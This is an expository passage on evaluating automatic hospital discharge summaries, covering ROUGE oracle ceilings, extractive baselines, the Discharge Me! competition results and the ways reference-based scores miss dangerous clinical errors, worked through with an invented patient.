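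Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm because it takes the option that looks best at each step and never reconsiders an earlier choice. It is still standard practice. *LexLattice* (2026), a method for summarizing documents in several languages, trains on greedy extracts, although it selects whole paragraphs, up to 40.

For the invented patient, ROUGE-1 F1 is easiest to calculate in a form that gives the same result as the earlier formula:

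F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the extract + words in the reference)

The reference has 14 words. Note N1 has six words, all of them in the reference, so N1 alone scores 2 × 6 ÷ (6 + 14), or 0.60. The table shows what the extract would score at each step if each remaining note were added separately.

| Extract so far | Add N1 | Add N2 | Add N3 | Add N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | **0.60** | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0 |
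| N1 | – | 0.67 | **0.72** | 0.46 |
| N1, N3 | – | **0.76** | – | 0.58 |
| N1, N2, N3 | – | – | – | 0.63 |

The program takes N1, then N3, then N2. It stops there because N4 ("Patient resting comfortably, no acute distress") shares no words with the reference, and adding it would lower the score to 0.63. The oracle extract is N1, N2 and N3, and the ceiling is 0.76.

A new sentence raises F1 only if the share of its words that produce new matches is more than half the current F1. When the program tests N2, F1 is 0.72, so more than 36% of the words in N2 must produce new matches. Two of its four words do, "for" and "pneumonia". If the doctor had written "Awaiting microbiology" instead of N3, no word would match, and the oracle extract would leave out the pending cultures even though they are in the notes.

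All four of the reference's main concepts are in the notes, so concept recall is 1. The ceiling is only 0.76 because the extract lacks the words "treated", "at" and "discharge" and has four words that the reference lacks, not because a quarter of the reference is missing from the notes. A low ceiling can come from rewording or from gaps in the notes, and an evaluator has to read some extracts beside their references to find out which.

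### Five oracles on the Columbia data

Adams and colleagues built five kinds of oracle extract for CLINSUM. When they chose sentences by ROUGE score, they used the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 F1.

- Top-K scores each source sentence separately against the reference and takes the best ones until the extract reaches a target length.
- Gain is the greedy algorithm.
- Sentence-Align goes through the reference sentence by sentence and takes the best-scoring source sentence for each.
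- Retrieval also goes through the reference sentence by sentence, but takes the closest sentence from other patients' reference summaries. It finds them with BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank texts by the words they share with a query.
- Sentence-Align plus Retrieval takes whichever of the two candidates scores higher for each reference sentence.

| Oracle | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
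|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Gain | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Sentence-Align | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Retrieval | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Sentence-Align plus Retrieval | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Top-K scores lowest because it picks each sentence without accounting for those it has already picked. Suppose the next day's note on the invented patient adds "Started apixaban yesterday for new atrial fibrillation." With room for two sentences, Top-K picks this one and N1, which have the highest individual scores, and its extract gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.52. Gain picks N1 and N3 and gets 0.72. Adams and colleagues kept exact duplicates out of all the extracts, but the notes also contain many slightly edited copies, and Top-K fills its extract with them.

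Sentence-Align picks a sentence from the notes for every sentence in the reference, so it covers more of the reference than Gain, which stops as soon as another sentence would lower the score. Sentence-Align scores slightly higher on both ROUGE measures. Since both oracles choose from the same notes, Gain's 0.50 can't be the highest score that copying allows, though researchers commonly report the greedy score as the upper bound.

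Gain and Sentence-Align also differ in how coherently their sentences are ordered, which ROUGE hardly measures. Adams and colleagues trained a model to tell a text from a copy with its sentences shuffled. It was right 86% of the time for the clinicians' own summaries and 75% for Sentence-Align, which follows the order of the reference. It did hardly better than guessing (54%) for Gain, which follows the order of the notes. A physician would probably find the Gain extract much harder to follow.

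About half of Gain's score comes from the first sentence it picks, which tends to match one early in the BHC, where pasted text is common. Each later sentence adds less. A system can therefore get about halfway to the ceiling with one well-chosen sentence that may not mention the treatment or the follow-up.

### Sentences from other patients

The Retrieval oracle contains nothing from the patient's own notes, yet it scores higher than Sentence-Align on ROUGE-1 (0.58 to 0.52) and comes close on ROUGE-2. The printed ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.29 is probably a mistake. An average F1 can't be higher than the midpoint of average precision and average recall, which Adams and colleagues report as 0.28 and 0.25, so the true F1 is at most about 0.27. In the combined oracle, 82% of the sentences come from other patients' summaries.

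Adams and colleagues think this suggests that discharge summaries have their own style and organization. Source notes are chronological, while clinicians tend to organize a BHC by the patient's problems, with the drugs and test results for each. BHC sentences are also longer than those in the notes and use more abbreviations, so a sentence from another patient's summary already has the right form.

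Retrieval probably also benefits from having more sentences to choose from. An average stay has about 1,060 source sentences, while the whole data set has nearly two million summary sentences. Retrieval searched only the training portion of the data set, but that still gave it a much better chance of finding a near match.

For the invented patient, a Retrieval extract might be "Treated for cellulitis. Started warfarin for new atrial fibrillation. Urine cultures pending at discharge." The skin infection (cellulitis), the older anticoagulant (warfarin) and the urine cultures are all wrong for this patient. But 11 of the 14 words match the reference, so ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.79, higher than the 0.76 for the best extract from the patient's own notes. Language models imitate document style well, so part of a high ROUGE score may come from phrases that fit almost any patient.

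### Why greedy search can miss the best extract

Scoring every combination of sentences is guaranteed to find the best extract. The invented patient's four notes allow only 15 combinations, and scoring them all confirms that 0.76 is the maximum. The notes from an average Columbia stay allow more than 10^300. Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, proved that finding the best extract is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of sentences grows.

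Greedy search is fast but can go wrong at the first step. Suppose the invented patient's notes contained the three sentences of the reference word for word, plus a handover line, "Pneumonia, atrial fibrillation, apixaban started, cultures pending." Copying the three exact sentences would score 1, but the handover line scores 0.67, more than any one of them, so the program takes it first. It then adds the sentences about the cultures and the pneumonia and stops at 0.83, because the full sentence about apixaban would repeat too much to raise the score.

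On news articles, the greedy method usually loses little. Hirao, Nishino and colleagues (2017), in *Enumeration of Extractive Oracle Summaries*, found the exact best extracts with integer linear programming, a standard way to make the best set of yes-or-no choices under a limit. On a 2004 set of news stories, the best extracts had an average ROUGE-1 of 0.427, compared with 0.412 for the greedy ones. When Schluter chose extracts for ROUGE-1, the two methods scored within 0.01 of each other on news, Wikipedia articles and court judgments. When the extracts were chosen for ROUGE-2, the greedy method scored about 0.03 higher on news, possibly because the scoring software cut its last sentence to fit the length limit, while the exact method had to use whole sentences.

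Neither paper tested hospital notes. Hirao and colleagues also worked with recall under a length limit. Their greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 32% of the best possible score, but the guarantee depends on a score that never falls when a sentence is added. F1 can fall, as it does when N4 is added, so the guarantee does not apply to the F1 oracles that Adams and colleagues used.

The choice of sentences varies much more than the score. On the 2004 news stories, only about half of the sentences that appeared in either the greedy or the best extract appeared in both. More than 80% of the reference summaries had several extracts tied for the best score, which Hirao and colleagues attribute to repeated content in the sources. Hospital notes also contain a lot of repetition, so ties are probably common there too.

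An oracle extract is therefore a poor standard for judging which sentences a system should have picked. For the same reason, Hirao and colleagues doubt that greedy extracts make suitable training data.

### Abstractive systems can score above the ceiling

The oracle ceiling applies only to systems that copy whole sentences. A system that writes its own sentences can exceed it by using the clinician's wording and dropping words that don't match. The nine-word draft that left out the invented patient's blood cultures had a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.78, above the ceiling of 0.76. The oracle extract mentions the cultures, so the draft is the more dangerous text despite its higher score.

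Shing and colleagues also warn that their oracle, which takes the source sentence with the best ROUGE-L for each reference sentence, isn't necessarily an upper bound for abstractive models. Their results include two cases where such models beat it. On family history, a system that picked sentences and then rewrote each one scored 0.616 on ROUGE-1 against the oracle's 0.557, and 0.505 on ROUGE-2 against 0.405. On the list of medications on admission, two other abstractive systems beat the oracle on ROUGE-2, with 0.519 and 0.509 against 0.477, but not on ROUGE-1.

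Both sections are short and formulaic. The average family history had 17 words, and clinicians often wrote a variant of "non-contributory", a phrase that a model can learn from other patients. Family history was also the section where the abstractive systems most often added medical terms found in neither the notes nor the reference. Two of the systems commonly wrote "no family history", though clinicians had often left that part of the notes blank. The phrase may be harmless when the reference reads "non-contributory", but the systems sometimes followed it with a disease that the notes never mentioned. A score above the ceiling is therefore not evidence that a draft is accurate.

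The BHC was much harder. The best abstractive system had a ROUGE-1 of 0.321, compared with 0.457 for the oracle. All these systems are from 2021 or earlier, so the gap doesn't show how close current language models would come to the oracle.

### What moves the ceiling

The oracle ceiling also depends on the score that the program maximizes. With ROUGE-2 instead of ROUGE-1, and with the notes in their original order, the program again starts with N1 and N3 and reaches 0.61. Adding N2 would lower the score to 0.52, because N2 shares only the word pair "for pneumonia" with the reference, so the oracle extract would leave out the pneumonia that the hospital had been treating.

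An oracle extract chosen by one measure may not score highest on another. On news stories, Schluter found that greedy extracts chosen for ROUGE-1 scored 0.505 on ROUGE-1 and 0.139 on ROUGE-2, while those chosen for ROUGE-2 scored 0.483 and 0.196. Shing and colleagues chose their oracle's sentences by ROUGE-L, so an ordinary extractive system scored slightly higher than the oracle on the brief hospital course, 0.514 to 0.507, when they used a measure that compares medical terms.

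Sentence order affects ROUGE-L. The invented patient's oracle extract has a ROUGE-L of 0.62 in the order N1, N2, N3, and 0.76 with N2 first, as in the reference. In *OrderSum*, Kwon and Lee (2025) took the usual greedy extracts for a large collection of news articles and tried every order of the sentences in each one. Reordering alone raised the ROUGE-L ceiling from 0.400 to 0.441. They also got slightly different ROUGE scores for the same summaries from two common programs.

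The ceiling also depends on the program that splits the notes into sentences. Clinical notes often lack full stops, and Adams and colleagues found that the splitter they wrote themselves still produced some very long sentences from lists imported from elsewhere in the record. If the invented patient's four notes were on one line, separated only by commas, the only possible extract would be the whole line, and the ceiling would fall from 0.76 to 0.63.

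Smaller units can't lower the best possible score, because any set of whole sentences is also a set of their parts. But they don't always help a real system. In *Exploring optimal granularity for extractive summarization of unstructured health records*, Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of model on 22,641 Japanese hospital stays with three units. ROUGE-1 was 0.319 with whole sentences, 0.362 with segments that each expressed one medical event, and 0.252 with single clauses, which in Japanese can be as short as a noun and a particle. For training, they marked the highest-scoring units in each stay as correct until the selection reached 1,200 characters. This is a Top-K oracle, so the models may have learned from examples with a lot of repetition.

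The ceiling also depends on the length limit. If the extract could have at most 12 words, the invented patient's ceiling would be 0.72, reached by extracting N1 and N3. Schluter's greedy ceilings for ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.505 for short news summaries to 0.836 for 805-word summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights. A system score of 0.48 would be close to the first ceiling and far below the second.

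A hospital therefore can't take 0.50 from the Columbia data as the ceiling for its own notes. It has to build oracle extracts from its own stays, using the same score, software, sentence splitter and length limit as for the system under test.

### A perfect score means agreement with the reference

Clinicians summarizing the same stay would not match each other's wording. Schluter scored one human summary of each set of news stories against three others and got a ROUGE-1 of 0.399, well below the greedy oracle's ceiling of 0.505 on the same collection. The comparison is rough, because the oracle had the references to work from and the human writers did not. Still, a system that scores below the ceiling may have written a good summary in different words.

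The oracle also copies the reference's faults. If the invented patient's clinician had forgotten to mention the blood cultures, the reference would have only nine words. The greedy program would stop after N1 and N2, because adding N3 would lower the score. The ceiling would rise from 0.76 to 0.84, but the oracle extract would lose the only item that needs action after discharge.

Copying from the notes does not guarantee a safe summary either. In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) had experts annotate errors in machine-written summaries copied largely from the notes. The experts found incorrect claims and critical omissions, which existing automatic measures missed.

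A draft identical to the original 14-word reference would score 1 on every version of ROUGE, but readers still wouldn't know who checks the cultures.

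## Simple extractive baselines and where a system stands against them

An oracle ceiling marks the top of the scale for systems that copy, and an extractive baseline marks the bottom. The baseline is a simple method that chooses sentences without using the reference, and a new system should beat it. Evaluators need both to interpret a score, because a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.27 could be a fair result or hardly better than chance.

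### What each baseline does

A random baseline copies random sentences from the notes until the extract reaches a set length. It scores above zero because the notes and the reference describe the same patient and share common words. A system should at least beat this baseline, which would show that it has found some relevant text.

A first-sentences baseline, which copies the opening of the source, is hard to beat on news because reporters put the main facts first. When Kwon and Lee had GPT-4o pick sentences from news articles, with three worked examples in the prompt, its selections scored slightly lower than the first three sentences of each article. The notes from a hospital stay start with the admission, so their first sentences mostly explain why the patient came in. A latest-sentences baseline copies from the end, where the notes describe the patient's condition near discharge.

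If each method may copy two of the invented patient's four notes, the first two score 0.67, the last two score 0.24, and a random pair scores 0.45 on average. A system could beat the latest-sentences baseline, which copies the last two notes, and still score below the random average. The pending blood cultures appear only in the last two notes, which score lower than the first two.

LexRank and TextRank pick out sentences whose wording recurs across the notes. They compare every pair of sentences, link those with similar wording, and score a sentence highly if it is linked to other high-scoring sentences, much as a search engine ranks web pages. A system that beats them does more than find what the notes repeat.

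To build a trained selector, developers use an oracle to mark which source sentences it would have copied for past stays, then train a model to predict those marks for a new stay. If a drafting tool does not beat a trained selector, the comparison gives no evidence, on this measure, that rewriting adds anything to copying.

Adams and colleagues ran three of these methods on the Columbia data:

| Baseline | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
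|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| LexRank | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Trained selector | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The trained selector's ROUGE-1 precision is almost the same as the random baseline's. Its lead comes from recall, which suggests that its extracts were longer. It also chose better sentences, since its ROUGE-2 precision was 0.10 and the random baseline's was 0.03.

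Adams and colleagues also ranked the sentences by how much each would add to the score, and checked where the selector's choices fell. Its first choice had a median rank of 7, a good result when an average stay has about 1,060 sentences. By the fifth choice the median rank was 42. The opening line of a BHC, often pasted text, is the easiest to find. Most of the treatment is described later, where the selector was weaker.

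Length also complicates a newer comparison. Ather, Saif and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization*, trained a selector on biomedical research articles and applied it unchanged to 500 hospital courses from MIMIC-IV. The selector scored 0.268 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.206 for the first three sentences and 0.135 for TextRank. But it copied 30% of the sentences in each source, while the first-sentences baseline copied only three. Their ROUGE-2 scores were nearly equal, at 0.072 and 0.071. A fair baseline should be the same length as the system's output.

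### Why repetition misleads in hospital notes

LexRank works well on most collections of text. If several newspapers cover an earthquake, each reporter decides separately to give the number of deaths, so a repeated fact is probably important. In hospital notes, a sentence is often repeated because somebody copied yesterday's note into today's. If the invented patient stayed six days and the line "Patient resting comfortably, no acute distress" appeared in slightly different words every day, LexRank would rank it above the single mention of the blood cultures.

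On the Columbia data, LexRank beat random sentences by only 0.01. The correlation between a sentence's LexRank score and its overlap with the reference was 0.29. Adams and colleagues read some of the results and found two main causes. Names, dates and data imported from other parts of the record recur constantly but rarely belong in a summary. LexRank also favors long imported lists that the sentence splitter left whole, because longer sentences are more likely to resemble others. The sentences it chose averaged 26.2 tokens, compared with 10.9 for all source sentences.

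Medical concepts that the notes mention more often are still more likely to appear in the BHC. This makes sense for a disease that doctors treat every day, but a test result that arrives once, on the last afternoon of the stay, may matter just as much.

### Copying a section by its heading

For some sections, a program can look for the heading in earlier notes and copy whatever follows it. Shing and colleagues built such a baseline for the seven sections they studied, and it scored surprisingly high on ROUGE for the two shortest, chief complaint and family history. When they inspected the output, they found that most of it was only the heading.

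When a reference includes its own heading, an extract can score by copying only that heading. For example, the invented reference "Chief complaint: shortness of breath and fever" has seven words, about the average length of a chief complaint in the data. An extract with only the words "Chief complaint" has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/7 and an F1 of 0.44, although it tells the reader nothing about the patient.

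Shing and colleagues found the problem partly by counting medical terms. For chief complaint, 97% of the terms in the baseline's output appeared in both the notes and the reference, but the output included only 50% of all such terms. For the BHC, both figures were below 1%, probably because daily notes rarely have a section with that heading. Removing headings from the references before scoring would stop a system from earning points this way.

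### One system, three verdicts

With a floor and a ceiling, an evaluator can calculate how far a system has come between them:

Share of the way = (system − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

A result of 0 means that the system is no better than the floor, and 1 means that it has reached the oracle. For the trained selector on the Columbia data, with random sentences as the floor and the Top-K oracle as the ceiling, the calculation is (0.27 − 0.17) ÷ (0.32 − 0.17), or 0.10 ÷ 0.15, which is 0.67. The other oracles give different answers:

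| Oracle used as the ceiling | Ceiling (ROUGE-1 F1) | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Gain | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Sentence-Align | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Retrieval | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Sentence-Align plus Retrieval | 0.66 | 0.20 |

A developer could truthfully report that the selector has come two-thirds of the way (0.67), and a critic that it has come one-fifth. The published scores are rounded to two decimals, so the 0.67 could be anything from 0.60 to 0.73.

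Gain and Sentence-Align are the fairest ceilings for a system that copies, because Top-K extracts are repetitive and the two Retrieval oracles use sentences about other patients. Measured against these two ceilings, the selector has covered about 30% of the distance from the baseline. A language model that writes its own sentences can score above 1 on the formula, so its score shows its position relative to the baseline and ceiling, not the share of possible improvement it has achieved.

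Using LexRank instead of random sentences as the floor lowers the Gain result only from 0.30 to 0.28. The choice of floor matters more when the simple methods' scores differ widely, as they did for the first three sentences and TextRank on the MIMIC-IV data.

The same kind of selector can come much closer to the oracle at one hospital than at another. In *Discharge Summary Hospital Course Summarisation of In Patient Electronic Health Record Text*, Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) tested TextRank, a trained selector and an oracle on MIMIC-III, which comes from a Boston hospital, and on the records of stroke patients at King's College Hospital in London, whose stays averaged 49 days. They scored extracts of different lengths with a version of ROUGE-L. With 15 sentences, the oracle scored 0.353 at both hospitals. The selector scored 0.311 in Boston and 0.160 in London, and TextRank scored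 0.283 and 0.129. The selector therefore closed 40% of the gap between TextRank and the oracle in Boston and 14% in London. With ten sentences, the figures were 66% and 43%. A hospital with long stays that relied only on the Boston result would expect too much from the same method.

### The Discharge Me! competition

Sixteen teams took part in Discharge Me! with the same data and the same scoring, so its results are the usual point of comparison for newer systems. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the 109,168 stays from MIMIC-IV in the dataset, all of patients who came in through the emergency department. Each stay had the emergency department's diagnosis codes, at least one radiology report and the discharge summary. The systems had to write their own versions of two sections of the clinician's summary, the BHC and the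 discharge instructions for the patient.

The organizers scored the systems on 250 hidden stays with eight automatic measures. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BLEU-4 and METEOR all depend mainly on shared wording. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meaning, MEDCON compares medical concepts, and AlignScore estimates factual consistency. For each measure, the organizers averaged the BHC score and the instructions score. The overall score was the plain average of the eight results, so the measures based mainly on shared wording made up five-eighths of it.

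| System | Overall score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| WisPerMed | 0.332 | 0.453 |
| HarmonAI Lab at Yale | 0.300 | 0.423 |
| aehrc | 0.297 | 0.414 |
| EPFL-MAKE | 0.289 | 0.444 |
| UF-HOBI | 0.286 | 0.401 |

The winning team generated drafts with several language models. For each stay, it chose the draft from the best-ranked model whose draft had between 100 and 180 words, because it had found that longer drafts often contained repetition or invented content.

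The official baseline was weak. The organizers had trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model, on radiology reports, and it struggled with the varied layout of discharge summaries. Published figures for its overall score differ. One is 0.126, but *EPFL-MAKE at "Discharge Me!"* (Wu, Boulenger and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.102. The lower figure fits better with Xu and colleagues' statement that every submission beat the baseline, since the last-placed team scored 0.104. Either way, beating a model trained on a different kind of document proves little. The organizers' overview reports no extractive baseline and no oracle, so the 0.332 can't be compared with either.

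The average over two sections also doesn't show how a system did on the harder one. On the full final test set of 10,962 stays, Wu and colleagues' system had a ROUGE-1 of 0.381 on the BHC and 0.428 on the instructions. The average, about 0.40, is lower than the 0.444 it got on the 250 hidden stays. The hidden stays may have been easier, because the organizers picked summaries short enough for clinicians to review.

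### How far the competition resembles writing from daily notes

The resemblance is weak because the main input was the rest of the finished discharge summary. Wu and colleagues measured how many word pairs each section shared with the BHC. The history of present illness, which explains why the patient came to hospital, scored 8.33 out of 100, more than three times as much as the next-highest section. When they removed it from the input, the system's overall score on the BHC fell by about 6%. In a real stay, a system has to put that history together from the admission note and whatever doctors learned later.

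Xu and colleagues acknowledge that sections placed after the BHC, such as the discharge diagnosis, may not be available when a clinician starts writing, and that they could not easily control which sections the teams used. Removing the discharge diagnosis lowered Wu and colleagues' score on the instructions by 7%.

The input is also much shorter. *ConTextual* (2025) uses a related benchmark built from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, where the source text averages 2,267 tokens. The notes of an average Columbia stay have more than five times as many.

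A study that did use notes got far lower scores. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, Rodrigues and Lopes (2025) had five language models write whole discharge summaries from MIMIC-III notes. To compare their best system, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example in the prompt, with the Discharge Me! entries, they averaged its scores over the same two sections. Its ROUGE-1 was 0.106, and the competition winner's was 0.453. The difference in input can't explain the whole gap, because the leading teams had trained their models on thousands of summaries from the hospital, while Gemini saw only one. Rodrigues and Lopes also counted a section as empty if the model or the clinician had left it out. Gaps in MIMIC-III made the task harder too. In their test set, the notes of a stay averaged 2,078 words and the discharge summary 2,081, so the models were expanding the notes more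 than condensing them.

### Newer language models

Most recent studies compare language models with one another. In Rodrigues and Lopes's study, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best ROUGE-1 for the whole summary, 0.309, compared with 0.223 for GPT-4. Rodrigues and Lopes reported no extractive baseline or oracle. Gemini scored only 0.146 on the BHC alone. This is below what random sentences scored on the Columbia data, but the two figures come from different hospitals and notes. Random sentences from the same MIMIC-III stays would have shown whether Gemini did worse than chance.

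Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, report much higher scores for 403 heart bypass operations from MIMIC-IV. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.398 on ROUGE-1 and Llama 3.1-70B scored 0.408. A smaller Llama model scored 0.307 without special training and 0.477 after training on bypass cases. The researchers' own system, LiteMedDoc, condenses the record into a timeline and gives the model summaries from similar past patients. It reached 0.528 using the smaller Llama model without special training.

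The last step in building LiteMedDoc raised ROUGE-1 from 0.415 to 0.528. In this step the researchers revised the prompt using earlier cases and kept revisions that scored well enough on the same eight automatic measures they later used for the test. The test cases were separate, but part of the gain may come from matching the hospital's house style. Long records remained difficult, with ROUGE-2 falling from 0.325 for records of up to 3,000 words to 0.111 for those of more than 5,000.

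Bypass operations follow a standard course, so one patient's summary can look a lot like another's. A simple baseline would copy the summary of the most similar earlier patient, and the researchers had 4,135 to choose from. They didn't report this baseline or any other extractive baseline or oracle. Without the copying baseline, a reader can't tell how much of the 0.528 depends on facts about the patient and how much on phrases that fit almost any bypass operation.

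Scores from ordinary hospital records are lower. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, six models with 8 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had ROUGE scores between 0.107 and 0.287 on discharge summaries. A penalty for overlong text changed the ranking. Meditron3, a medical model, had the highest score before the penalty but fell from 0.287 to 0.144, and Llama 3.1 came first with 0.169.

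Dua and colleagues come closer to using a ceiling, because they separately counted the facts in physicians' summaries that the notes support and that a model could therefore have found. Of those 6,301 facts, Llama-3.3-70B included 2,091 (33%) and the medical model Med42 included 2,700 (43%). The study still lacks an extractive baseline to serve as a floor, which a few sentences copied from each stay's physician notes would have supplied.

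The models in these studies are well behind the best current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what a hospital could buy today. A hospital testing a new tool can easily add the missing comparisons by scoring random, first and latest sentences and a Sentence-Align oracle on the same stays and at the same length as the drafts.

### Copying as a safety measure

Extractive methods also appeal to hospitals because they cannot make up a sentence. Shing and colleagues argue that a clinician can trace each copied sentence to its note and read it in context. In one of their examples, a system that rewrote each sentence changed a patient's baseline creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, from 1.3 to 1.5, while the systems that only copied kept 1.3. In a worse error described by Searle and colleagues, the clinician had written "No documented hypoxia at this hospital", meaning no record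 of low blood oxygen, but a model wrote that the patient was hypoxic on admission.

The copied text in Shing and colleagues' example also had faults. Under past medical history, one extract listed nine entries about drugs before the first disease. One was an antibiotic for pneumonia that the patient's son said the patient had taken two weeks earlier. A hurried reader could mistake it for current treatment.

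A copied sentence can mislead in several ways even though every word is in the notes:

- It can be out of date, like the note about starting apixaban once a doctor has stopped the drug.
- It can lose a negation. If a note has the heading "Ruled out" above the line "Pulmonary embolism", a program that copies only the second line reports a blood clot in the lungs that the patient never had.
- It can belong to someone else. From "Father had a stroke. Takes warfarin." a program may copy only the second sentence, and the patient appears to be on the father's anticoagulant.

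Ather and colleagues ran automatic tests on their selector's output and found that the selector had trouble preserving important findings and negations. They conclude that copying keeps out content that isn't in the source but doesn't prevent omissions or errors of context.

Longer extracts reduce some of these risks, because they are more likely to include the sentence that corrects a statement. Shing and colleagues prefer too much text to too little, because a clinician can ignore irrelevant text but cannot see what is missing. Their trained selector with the highest recall on the BHC included 70% of the medical terms it could have included, but only 15% of the terms in its output were relevant, so few family doctors would read the whole document.

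Shing and colleagues propose keeping the extract from which the draft was written, so that a clinician who doubts a statement can look up the copied sentences and then the notes around them. The clinician then knows that somebody wrote the sentence, but still has to check whether it was about this patient and still true on the day of discharge.

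## What scores against a reference miss

A developer who compares drafts by ROUGE picks the one with the highest score, which for the invented patient could be a dangerous draft. The table shows ROUGE-1 F1 scores for three drafts against the 14-word reference. Only exact matches count, so "culture" does not match "cultures".

| Draft | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Treated for pneumonia. Stopped apixaban for new atrial fibrillation. Blood cultures pending at discharge." | 13 of 14 | 0.93 |
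| "Treated for pneumonia. Started apixaban for new atrial fibrillation." | 9 of 9 | 0.78 |
| "Received antibiotics for lung infection. New AF, now anticoagulated with apixaban. Culture results outstanding." | 3 of 14 | 0.21 |

The top draft differs from the reference by one word, and its F1 is well above the invented patient's oracle ceiling of 0.76, which is reached by copying notes N1, N2 and N3. A family doctor who believed this draft would not renew the apixaban, and the patient would lose its protection against stroke. The bottom draft is correct and mentions the cultures, but it shares only the words "for", "new" and "apixaban" with the reference. Turning on stemming, which reduces words to their roots before matching, would raise its score only to 0.29.

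### Scores that compare meaning

BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A language model called BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. The program then takes three steps:

1. For each word in the draft, it finds the most similar word in the reference. The average of these similarities is the precision.
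2. For each word in the reference, it finds the most similar word in the draft. The average is the recall.
3. It combines the two into an F1, as ROUGE does.

BERTScore gives a paraphrase partial credit for writing "infection" where the reference has "pneumonia", or "outstanding" where it has "pending". *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025), which describes a yearly competition in biomedical text processing, cites this tolerance of rewording as the reason for ranking clinical summaries by BERTScore.

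MEDCON matches medical concepts by their codes, as concept recall does, but it calculates an F1 between the draft and the reference. Words such as "for" and "at" no longer count, and "AF" matches "atrial fibrillation" if the program recognizes the abbreviation. The draft without the cultures has three of the reference's four main concepts, so its concept F1 is 0.86. The paraphrase may still lose points, because "lung infection" is a broader term than "pneumonia" and can have a different code.

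Neither method adequately penalizes the draft that says "stopped". It contains all four concepts, so its concept F1 is 1. Its BERTScore would probably also be very high, because "started" and "stopped" appear in the same kinds of sentence and so get similar lists of numbers. If their similarity were 0.8 and every other word matched perfectly, the draft would score (13 + 0.8) ÷ 14, or 0.99. Both measures can give this draft, the most dangerous one, a higher score than ROUGE does.

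Errors of dose, timing and severity cause the same difficulty. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that gave a patient's temperature as 39.0 °C, a high fever, when the record had a normal 36.6 °C. Another stated that an abdominal ultrasound had not been performed, although the record contained a referral for one. *A Method to Automate the Discharge Summary Hospital Course for Neurology Patients* (Hartman, Bapat and colleagues, 2023) reports that its system sometimes swapped the dates of two procedures. If both dates are still in the text, the swap changes neither ROUGE-1 nor a score based on concepts. "Mild" and "severe" kidney injury also count as the same concept unless the program has separate codes for them.

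Such errors affect the score even less in a summary of normal length. The average BHC in the Columbia data has 262 tokens, so one wrong word lowers ROUGE-1 F1 by about 0.004.

BERTScore also varies little between texts, which makes small differences hard to interpret. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* compared physicians' model-assisted notes with the model's drafts and with manually written notes. ROUGE-L was 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the manual notes, while BERTScore was 0.97 and 0.93. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* uses a form of ROUGE instead of a measure of similarity in meaning because clinical text often has to keep the exact term, and a paraphrase can introduce an error that such a measure does not detect.

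### Word order

The order of events can change what a summary means. Suppose a reference reads "Had a stroke. Started apixaban." and a draft reads "Started apixaban. Had a stroke." In the reference the drug is a response to the stroke, but in the draft it has failed to prevent the stroke. ROUGE-1 is still 1 because the words are the same. ROUGE-2 falls to 0.75 and ROUGE-L to 0.6, but in a long summary one swapped pair of sentences would make little difference to either score.

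Scores for whole summaries have the same weakness. Adams and colleagues' Sentence-Align and Gain oracle extracts had nearly equal ROUGE scores, although a trained model could hardly tell the order of the Gain sentences from a shuffled order.

An ordinary measure of coherence would not solve this either. Many depend on whether the same person or thing recurs from one sentence to the next, but over 66% of the medical concepts appeared only once in the clinicians' BHCs. Clinicians move from one problem to the next, so a good BHC changes subject abruptly. Adams and colleagues recommend measures that check whether each problem is next to its own drugs and test results.

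### When clinicians prefer the text with the lower score

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied the notes emergency physicians write when they pass a patient to a hospital ward. The team trained Llama-2, an older open model, on 1,500 stays at a New York hospital and held back 100 for testing. Three emergency physicians rated the model's note and the physician's note for 50 patients on scales from 1 to 5.

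| Measure | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| Completeness, rated by physicians | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness, rated by physicians | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness, rated by physicians | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety, rated by physicians | 4.06 | 4.50 |

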